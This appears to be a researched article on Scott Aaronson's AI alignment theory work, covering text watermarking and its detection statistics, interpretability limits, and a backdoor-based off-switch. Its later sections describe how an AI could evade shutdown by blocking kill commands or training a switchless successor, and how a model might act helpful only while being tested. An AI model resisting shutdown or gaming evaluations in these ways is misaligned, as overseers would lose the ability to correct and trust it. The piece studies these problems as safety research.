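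Sutskever wanted Aaronson to attack the alignment problem directly. In their weekly calls, Aaronson would describe his concrete projects, and Sutskever would encourage him and then ask for "the mathematical definition of goodness", or for a complexity-theoretic account of what it means for an AI to love humanity. Aaronson would promise to keep thinking about it, but he told Filan he had little progress to report. He found it more productive to start with a problem that was "more annoying than existential", which led him to watermarking.

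Peter Shenkin, a reader of the announcement, asked Aaronson to complete the sentence "I will know that my AI is safe if I can show...". Aaronson answered that the field had no agreed definition and that finding one was part of the work. He said theoretical computer scientists had faced a similar problem when defining "efficient" and "pseudorandom", though he admitted that this question also involved 3,000 years of moral philosophy. Another reader, Michael Gogins, asked how an AI could align with human values that were inconsistent and hypocritical. Aaronson said one could imagine telling an AI to predict what a group of unusually thoughtful and brave people would agree on after 10,000 years of discussion, and to adopt that, though somebody would have to choose if they still disagreed.

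The examples from computer science are somewhat encouraging because they show that a vague idea can be given an exact and useful definition. But people have deep conflicts of interest over what an AI should value, which they did not have over the meaning of "pseudorandom."

A commenter named mtraven had a different objection. Even if someone found the right definition, a proof about an intelligent system's mathematical description might not cover the way the physical system fails. For example, perfect encryption does not help if an attacker can work out the message from changes in a computer's power consumption. Mtraven therefore thought that AI safety needed comprehensive systems engineering more than formal mathematics. Aaronson did not reply.

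The sum-check example shows how serious the objection is. Suppose a dishonest prover can read the verifier's memory and sees that the random x will be 10. It still claims the sum is 5, but it now sends 59 + 89x. Modulo 101, this gives 59 at x = 0 and 47 at x = 1, which add up to 5. At x = 10 it gives 40, the true value, so the prover can answer every later question honestly and the verifier will accept a false claim. The theorem is still correct, but it assumes the prover can't know x in advance, and the system has broken that assumption. mtraven was therefore right that proof alone would not be enough and has to be combined with engineering.

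### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Aaronson described the exponential gap between solving NP-complete problems and checking their solutions as a conjecture. Its standard form was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The goal of the puzzle is to set n variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three of the variables. There are 2ⁿ combinations to try. According to the hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT takes at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero.

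In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), after one of its models found the main algorithm without human input. In the title, 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

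For 3-SAT, then, the gap Aaronson mentioned is not exponential in the number of variables, though it may still be huge. An algorithm taking 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis but eventually be slower than any polynomial-time algorithm, so P versus NP remains open. IP = PSPACE is unaffected because its proof doesn't depend on assumptions about how hard any problem is to solve.

The refutation undercuts one of Aaronson's replies from 2022. When a reader imagined an AI turning the whole moon into a computer, Aaronson answered that even a quantum computer of that size would soon reach a limit on NP-complete problems, if one believed the quantum version of the hypothesis. That version is also false, since a quantum computer can run the new algorithm. But he had not relied on such limits to keep people safe. When another reader suggested that the hardness of NP-complete problems made the worst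 scenarios less likely, he recalled the joke about two people running from a bear, in which one only needs to outrun the other. Likewise, an AI would only have to find better solutions than the smartest humans do, even if it couldn't solve these problems efficiently.

The refutation is also a good example of a weak agent checking a strong one. A proof checker, which is a fairly simple program, could confirm the result without anyone having to trust the AI that produced it. This was possible because "3-SAT" and "number of steps", unlike "nice to humans", have exact definitions.

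### What counts as an explanation

Aaronson's question about explanations also lacked a definition of what an explanation is. He told Filan that one could explain a pebble's fall by saying that spacetime is curved, that the Earth is nearby or that he let go of it, and that the right answer depended on why someone was asking. But he did not think defining an explanation was hopeless. Mathematicians of the 1700s would probably have doubted that anyone could define a proof, and logicians such as Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell later helped to do it. He also admired the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causes, which is based on what would happen if someone intervened. For example, making it rain would wet the ground, but wetting the ground would not make it rain. Aaronson had tried to apply complexity theory to Pearl's ideas and had mostly rediscovered known results.

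Researchers can see what every neuron in a neural network is doing, which they can't do with a brain. Aaronson was impressed by an experiment by Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt, who used prompts full of wrong answers to get language models to continue giving wrong answers. They could still find a representation of the true answer in the inner layers, but the model overrode it before producing its output. No theory explained why the method worked or when it would fail. Most progress in interpretability was similarly empirical, and Aaronson found that his own skills gave him little advantage there. He still held this view of the wider field in November 2024, when the abstract for his webinar, Rutgers University's *AI Safety and Theoretical Computer Science* (2024), described progress in AI safety as almost entirely empirical.

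Complexity theory sets some limits on what anyone can learn from a network. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk he gave remotely to the British institute's workshop in October 2025, Aaronson said that deciding whether any input makes a given network output 1 is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Cryptography could also hide some facts about a network from anyone who reads its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. A fast method that explains everything about every network is therefore very unlikely.

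Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, asked a narrower question, now known as the no-coincidence conjecture. It concerns a network that takes 2n bits as input and outputs n numbers. If the weights are random, each output should be positive about half the time. With n = 10, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. If the outputs behave like coin flips, each input has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making all ten outputs negative, so about 1,024 inputs should do so. A network with no such input would be an astonishing coincidence unless its structure explained it.

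Christiano conjectured that for any network without an all-negative output, there is a short piece of evidence that lets a fast algorithm tell it from a random network with, say, 99% confidence. If a network does have an all-negative output, that is easy to prove by exhibiting an input that produces it. Aaronson suggested thinking of that output as the one in which the AI kills everybody. If the conjecture is true, then whenever a network never does this, there is a reason that people could verify.

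Aaronson was skeptical, because he suspected that when a network has such an unlikely property, the reason might usually be too obscure for anyone to extract. He liked the question because it has a definite answer, and either answer would bear on the prospects for interpretability. He was less sure than Christiano about how closely this research was tied to alignment. He had told Filan that a theory of such arguments would be wonderful in its own right and might help with alignment, but might also help people build more capable AI.

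John Dunbar, an undergraduate at UT Austin, worked with Aaronson on what a "random network" should mean here. In some designs, a network with random weights gives nearly the same output for every input, which makes the question pointless. Their paper, *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), shows that when networks are exponentially wider than they are deep, the outputs for different inputs become uncorrelated exactly when the activation function, the rule each neuron applies to its total input, averages zero over the standard bell curve. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doesn't meet this condition because it averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Subtracting that constant from the function makes the average zero. (The posted text of the talk gives the constant as 1/√π, apparently by mistake.) The result identifies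 which networks the conjecture should be about, but does not prove or disprove it.

Aaronson had also taken up a question from Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center. The full record of a model's training may reveal facts about the model that are hard to find from its weights alone. Neyman asked whether a short summary of the training would always do just as well. Aaronson offered a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. The training record is a very long number x, and the model is bˣ modulo N, where N is the product of two large primes, p and q. Anyone who knows x can quickly compute cˣ modulo N for other numbers c. The remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1) is a short summary that would work just as well, but nobody knows how to compute it, or any other summary that works, without factoring N. If this holds up, researchers who want to understand a model may sometimes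 need the whole record.

### Learning where a wrong query kills

In ordinary learning theory, a bad query wastes a step, but Aaronson wanted to know what happens when a bad query can be fatal. He called this problem "Minesweeper learning," after the computer game in which a player uncovers squares on a grid. Each safe square shows how many of its neighbors hide mines, and uncovering a mine ends the game.

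A simpler example shows how much caution can slow a learner down. Points are numbered from 1 to 1,024, and the learner knows that point 1 is safe. Either all the others are safe too, or every point from some threshold upward is lethal, which makes 1,024 possibilities. If queries were harmless, the learner could find the right one in 10 queries by binary search, which halves the remaining possibilities each time. But the first query would be at point 513, and if all the possibilities are equally likely, the learner would have a one-in-two chance of dying on that query.

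Now suppose that querying a safe point reveals only whether the next point is lethal. A learner that takes no risks must query point 1, then point 2 if that is safe, and so on. If no point is lethal, it needs 1,023 queries to find out. One query would be enough if each safe query revealed the distance to the threshold. The number of queries depends on how much a safe query reveals about nearby dangers, and Aaronson told a reader that there was no hope of learning without some assumption about this.

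He admitted that the topic had no obvious application to AI safety, but he suggested one. People who build AI have to decide how large to make a network and how long to train it. The system might become dangerous if they go too far, but if they are too timid, they learn nothing, including how to defend against dangerous systems. Starting small and scaling up gradually seems sensible, but he knew of no principled way to decide how gradually. The threshold example suggests that the answer depends on whether there is any warning in one system that the next will be dangerous, and how far ahead that warning comes.

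In a comment on the announcement, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy described a learner that starts with behavior it knows to be safe and uses it to discover other safe actions. The drawback, she said, was that such a learner would never take a long-term risk. Aaronson replied that her idea was the closest he had seen to his own. He had been imagining an adversary who picks the worst possible environment from a known family, and he wanted to find the strategy that survives with the fewest queries whenever survival is possible.

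Aaronson said in his November 2022 lecture that playing Minesweeper optimally was NP-hard. When a reader questioned this, he stated it more carefully, saying that for some positions it is NP-hard to decide whether any safe move exists. He did not know whether such positions come up often in real games, or of any good bound on a perfect player's chance of winning. One reader pointed out that it could not exceed the chance of surviving the first click, and Aaronson agreed but asked for a better bound.

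Aaronson seems to have moved on from this project. He did not mention Minesweeper learning in his October 2025 talk, and it is missing from the abstract of a later lecture, Stony Brook University's *Theoretical Computer Science and AI Alignment*. Both include a related problem, out-of-distribution generalization, which is how a model behaves in situations unlike those it trained on. Since the 1980s, theorists have been able to explain why a model that does well on its training examples also does well on new examples of the same kind, but they can prove much less about unfamiliar ones. Aaronson argued that alignment could be seen as a case of this problem. Any model a reputable company releases will have said in testing that it wants to help people, and the company needs to know whether it will still act helpfully after release or said so only because it knew it was being tested.

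## What he worked on at OpenAI

Five months into his leave, Aaronson told the students in Austin that he had looked for projects that addressed a real safety worry, that theoretical computer science could contribute to, and that OpenAI could deploy in GPT or another current system. He had been afraid that nothing would meet all three conditions. Minesweeper learning had no obvious use in a current system, but his main project, a watermark for text, seemed to meet all three.

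The watermark hides a signal, detectable only with a secret key, in the model's choice of words. Aaronson wanted to make it harder to hand in GPT's essays as one's own, flood blogs with propaganda, or incriminate people by imitating their style. Nearly every misuse he could think of required hiding GPT's involvement, so he thought one tool might hinder most of them. This was too optimistic, because the misuses he mentioned to Filan the following spring included getting bomb-making advice and searching for security holes in software, and neither requires showing the text to anyone.

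OpenAI could instead have stored everything GPT wrote and searched the records, but Aaronson saw two problems with that. Telling one person whether GPT had written a text might reveal what other people were using it for. GPT might also have produced a text only because it was the obvious one, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers. OpenAI could also have trained a classifier to tell AI writing from human writing, but Aaronson judged in his May 2023 slides that classifiers were not reliable enough.

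### How the watermark works

At each step, GPT assigns a probability to each of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI's server normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson left the probabilities alone and changed only where the randomness came from. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) states his rule in a form equivalent to this one:

1. For each candidate token i, the server puts the secret key, the last few tokens and the candidate into a pseudorandom function. This gives a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key.
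2. The server calculates rᵢ^(1/pᵢ), where pᵢ is the model's probability for that token, and picks the token with the largest result.
3. To check a text later, the detector works out r again for each token in it and adds up −ln(1 − r). An unusually high total indicates the watermark.

Suppose the model gives "cold" a probability of 0.75 and "wet" a probability of 0.25, and the function gives them 0.6 and 0.8. Then "cold" gets 0.6^(4/3), or about 0.51, and "wet" gets 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so the server picks "cold" despite its smaller number. An unlikely token needs a very high number to win. With 0.9, "wet" would have gotten about 0.66 and won.

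The exponent 1/pᵢ makes each token win with exactly the probability the model gave it. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) notes in its proof that token i, with the number r, beats another token j if rⱼ is less than r^(pⱼ/pᵢ). Since rⱼ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of that is also r^(pⱼ/pᵢ). The chance that token i beats all the others is the product of these chances, which is r^((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) because the other probabilities add up to 1 − pᵢ. The average of this product over all values of r is pᵢ. For "wet", with a probability of 1/4, the product is r³, and its average between 0 and 1 is 1/4.

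Many people doubted that a watermark could be added without affecting the text. In August 2026 the technology blogger John Gruber wrote that he did not see how anyone could put a detectable signal into the choice of words without changing the meaning. Aaronson, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, replied to readers who raised this that the server picks one of many possible texts, so there was never an original for the watermark to spoil. He was right about his own scheme. But as one of those readers pointed out, some other watermarks do raise the probabilities of certain words, and Gruber had apparently relied on a description of one of those.

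Another reader asked how the detector could work without the prompt, since the model's probabilities depend on it. Aaronson said this was the main technical problem his scheme had solved. The detector doesn't need the probabilities, because r depends only on the key and a few neighboring tokens in the text.

In this scheme, the same few tokens always produce the same numbers, so a server that used the rule for every token would answer a repeated prompt in the same words each time. If users want variety, the server has to make some choices using ordinary randomness. Someone who collected enough outputs might also notice the repeated choices. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir later improved the scheme so that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish watermarked text from ordinary text without the key.

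### How much text the detector needs

In text without the watermark, r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The score −ln(1 − r) then averages 1 per token, with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose a model always has two equally likely tokens to choose from. Both exponents are 2, so the server picks the token with the larger r. The chance that the larger of two random numbers is below x is x², so its density is 2x. The average score is therefore the integral of 2x · (−ln(1 − x)) from 0 to 1, which is 1.5. A hundred watermarked tokens score about 150, compared with about 100 for ordinary text. The standard deviation of the ordinary total is √100, or 10, so the gap is five standard deviations. Ordinary text of this length would reach 150 only about six times in a million.

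With k equally likely tokens, the average score is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k. For large k, this is close to the natural logarithm of k plus Euler's constant, about 0.577. Aaronson had told the students, with some delight, that this constant turned up in his proof.

Predictable text carries almost no signal. If a token is certain, the server picks it whatever its r is, and the average score stays at 1. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the average rises only to about 1.05, and the detector would need roughly 10,700 tokens to get the same gap of five standard deviations. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) reports that Aaronson proved a general result: detection succeeds with high probability once the number of tokens is large compared with 1 divided by the square of the average entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. Halving the entropy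 therefore makes the required text about four times as long. The paper also proposes a test that is more efficient in theory.

It is less clear how much signal computer code can carry. Aaronson thought most code had plenty of entropy, since programmers can choose variable names and can write either c = a + b or c = b + a. A reader called VZ replied that most projects use formatting tools that remove many of these choices, and that AI models copy the conventions of the code around them.

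Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype in 2022. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. This fits the mathematics if real text is usually more predictable than coin flips. Changing a few words weakens the signal only slightly, because each change affects only the scores of nearby tokens, but more thorough rewriting can remove it.

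Aaronson promised a paper in his May 2023 slides but never published one. He said that by the time he sat down to write it, other researchers had taken up the scheme and moved on. They worked from his talks instead. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) describes his method as the first watermark that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and as a baseline in many studies.

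### Why OpenAI held it back

Aaronson hoped OpenAI would include the watermark in future versions of GPT, but the company did not release it during his leave. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the tool had existed for almost two years and was intensely debated inside the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT* (2024). Willison (2024) quoted the Journal's account of a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, in which people around the world favored an AI detection tool by four to one.

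OpenAI gave its own reasons on August 4, in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It had put images, audio and video first because it considered them riskier than text. It called the text watermark highly accurate but trivial for bad actors to get around. It also worried about stigmatizing people who use AI to write in English as a second language, and about the total number of false alarms in a large volume of text.

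A detector that wrongly flags one human text in a million would raise about a thousand false alarms in a billion human texts. OpenAI could require a higher score before flagging a text, but the detector would then miss more short passages. The worry about stigma has less to do with accuracy. The watermark does not cause a foreign student's own prose to be mistaken for GPT's, but it could expose a student who had used GPT to polish an essay, and the school would have to decide whether that was cheating. The watermark may still catch careless cheats, even though more careful ones can get around it.

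Aaronson's explanation was that OpenAI's leaders mostly feared customers would dislike watermarking and move to a competitor that didn't use it. OpenAI's update did not mention this concern. If he is right, every company had a reason to wait for the others, even if all of them would have accepted a common rule. He hoped California would impose one, but the state required watermarks only for audiovisual content.

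### Google, Anthropic and the European Union

Google went ahead with watermarking without a common rule. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* records that Google published SynthID-Text in October 2024, was already using it in its Gemini models, and called it the first text watermark deployed at scale. The server draws several candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities, then picks one through a knockout tournament decided by keyed pseudorandom scores. Aaronson considered this extremely similar to his own method.

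Google served watermarked answers to some Gemini users to test whether they noticed, and found no statistically significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). But Google let few people use its detector. Aaronson complained that this made the watermark of limited use to his colleagues, who had been begging him for a way to tell whether students were cheating.

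The EU then set the common rule that California had not. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated text in a way machines can detect, with an exception for very short text, according to ACS's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to Ball's *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026). The European Commission has found no single technique, watermarking included, that meets the Act's standards, and it expects companies to combine several, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*.

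Anthropic announced in August that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text, and traced the approach to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. Anthropic applied the watermark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit it to Europe, and Aaronson responded by thanking the EU.

OpenAI followed on October 5, more than two years after Aaronson's leave ended. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, would cover ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, and that business customers who build on OpenAI's models could turn it on anywhere. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages when set to flag 1% of unmarked ones by mistake, and 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

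These figures support some of OpenAI's earlier caution. At that setting, a teacher who checked one short passage from each of 100 honest students would wrongly accuse one of them on average. A longer essay would allow a much stricter setting. But most teachers cannot run the test, because OpenAI is giving researchers access to its detector first and Anthropic restricts access to its own. On December 2, Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, quoted Aaronson as "gratified" by the law and "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.

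Watermarking therefore met his first test, though this took four years and required a law. Whether it met the second depends on which worries count. Some of his alignment colleagues told him they cared much more about a superintelligence wiping out humanity than about undergraduates' term papers. Aaronson answered that watermarking raised the general question of whether anyone could mark an AI so that people would always recognize its outputs. He wanted a watermark in a text's ideas, so that it would survive rewording.

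Boaz Barak and others have proved that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can withstand every attack. One assumption is that an attacker can move between good versions of a text through small random changes. Alex Selby, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, doubted this assumption because some good versions may be reachable only by a complete rewrite. The theorem makes a perfect watermark unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one that takes a lot of work to remove.

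### A cryptographic off-switch

Aaronson's other new idea in 2022 was to hide an AI's off-switch inside its weights. An AI pursuing a goal has a reason to disable its off-switch, since it cannot achieve the goal once someone turns it off.

He took the method from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir. A backdoor is a secret input that makes a model do something its trainer chose in advance. The paper argued that, in certain simple models, including two-layer networks, a trainer could plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm would find, even with full access to the weights. The argument relied on the assumption that certain problems are hard, such as finding a group of nodes, all connected to one another, that someone has hidden in a large random network.

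Some people took this as bad news, because it meant that inspecting a model might not reveal everything it would do. Aaronson suggested that the people training a powerful AI could use such a backdoor themselves, by training the AI to shut down when it received a particular strange input and keeping that input secret. The AI might suspect that the backdoor existed, but it would not know how to remove it without rebuilding itself from scratch and perhaps losing abilities it wanted to keep.

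The plan required more than the paper offered. The method would have to work in large networks, which was an open problem. People would have to keep the secret and still be able to send the input to an AI that was resisting them. Most importantly, the AI would have to be unable to remove a switch it could not find.

By October 2025, Aaronson no longer thought that the last condition followed from the cryptography. An AI could surround itself with a separate program that blocked anything resembling a shutdown command, or train a second AI with the same goals and no switch. Gunn, Christ and Neekon Vafa had also pointed out technical problems in the paper, which put the original result in some doubt. Aaronson now wanted a definition of a backdoor that a model could remove only by giving up abilities it valued. Without such a definition, the off-switch remains a suggestion, and it is weakest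 against the very capable systems he intended it for.

### His assessment, and his research since

Aaronson described his results modestly in that same talk, more than a year after he left OpenAI. He said that the field's progress was still almost entirely empirical, and that the fear was that such methods would fail when it mattered most, against a superintelligence. He had hoped to find out what theorists could do about this, but after a few years he still had no systematic answer, only "a collection of vignettes", problems where theory had helped or plausibly could.

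Aaronson's watermark is a complete piece of theory that led to working products, but it deals with people misusing AI. His ideas about controlling an AI that resists its makers were still mostly questions when he left OpenAI.

He has continued to work on them in Austin. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave him a three-year grant to build a group that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. In late 2025 he was recruiting doctoral students, as well as postdoctoral fellows to start in fall 2026. He also invited alignment researchers to send the group their problems, since he wanted it to act as "a sort of theory consulting shop". His work with Dunbar on random networks and his RSA example both began with questions from the Alignment Research Center.

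The group's interest in how models behave in unfamiliar situations also goes back to his time at OpenAI. His May 2023 slides illustrate it with a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until January 1, 2030, and blue after that. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green", yet nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. A model that is helpful only until its tests are over poses the same problem, because it would pass the same tests as a model that stays helpful.

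Aaronson suspected that the solution was sparsity, a preference for rules with few parts. A neural network's design can enforce sparsity, and so can training methods that shrink unnecessary weights. "Green" looks simpler than "grue" because it needs no date. But Goodman also defined "bleen", which means blue until 2030 and green after that. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", which means grue until 2030 and bleen afterward. A theorem about sparsity would therefore have to show which rules are simple for the network itself. In October 2025 Aaronson was still looking for such theorems.
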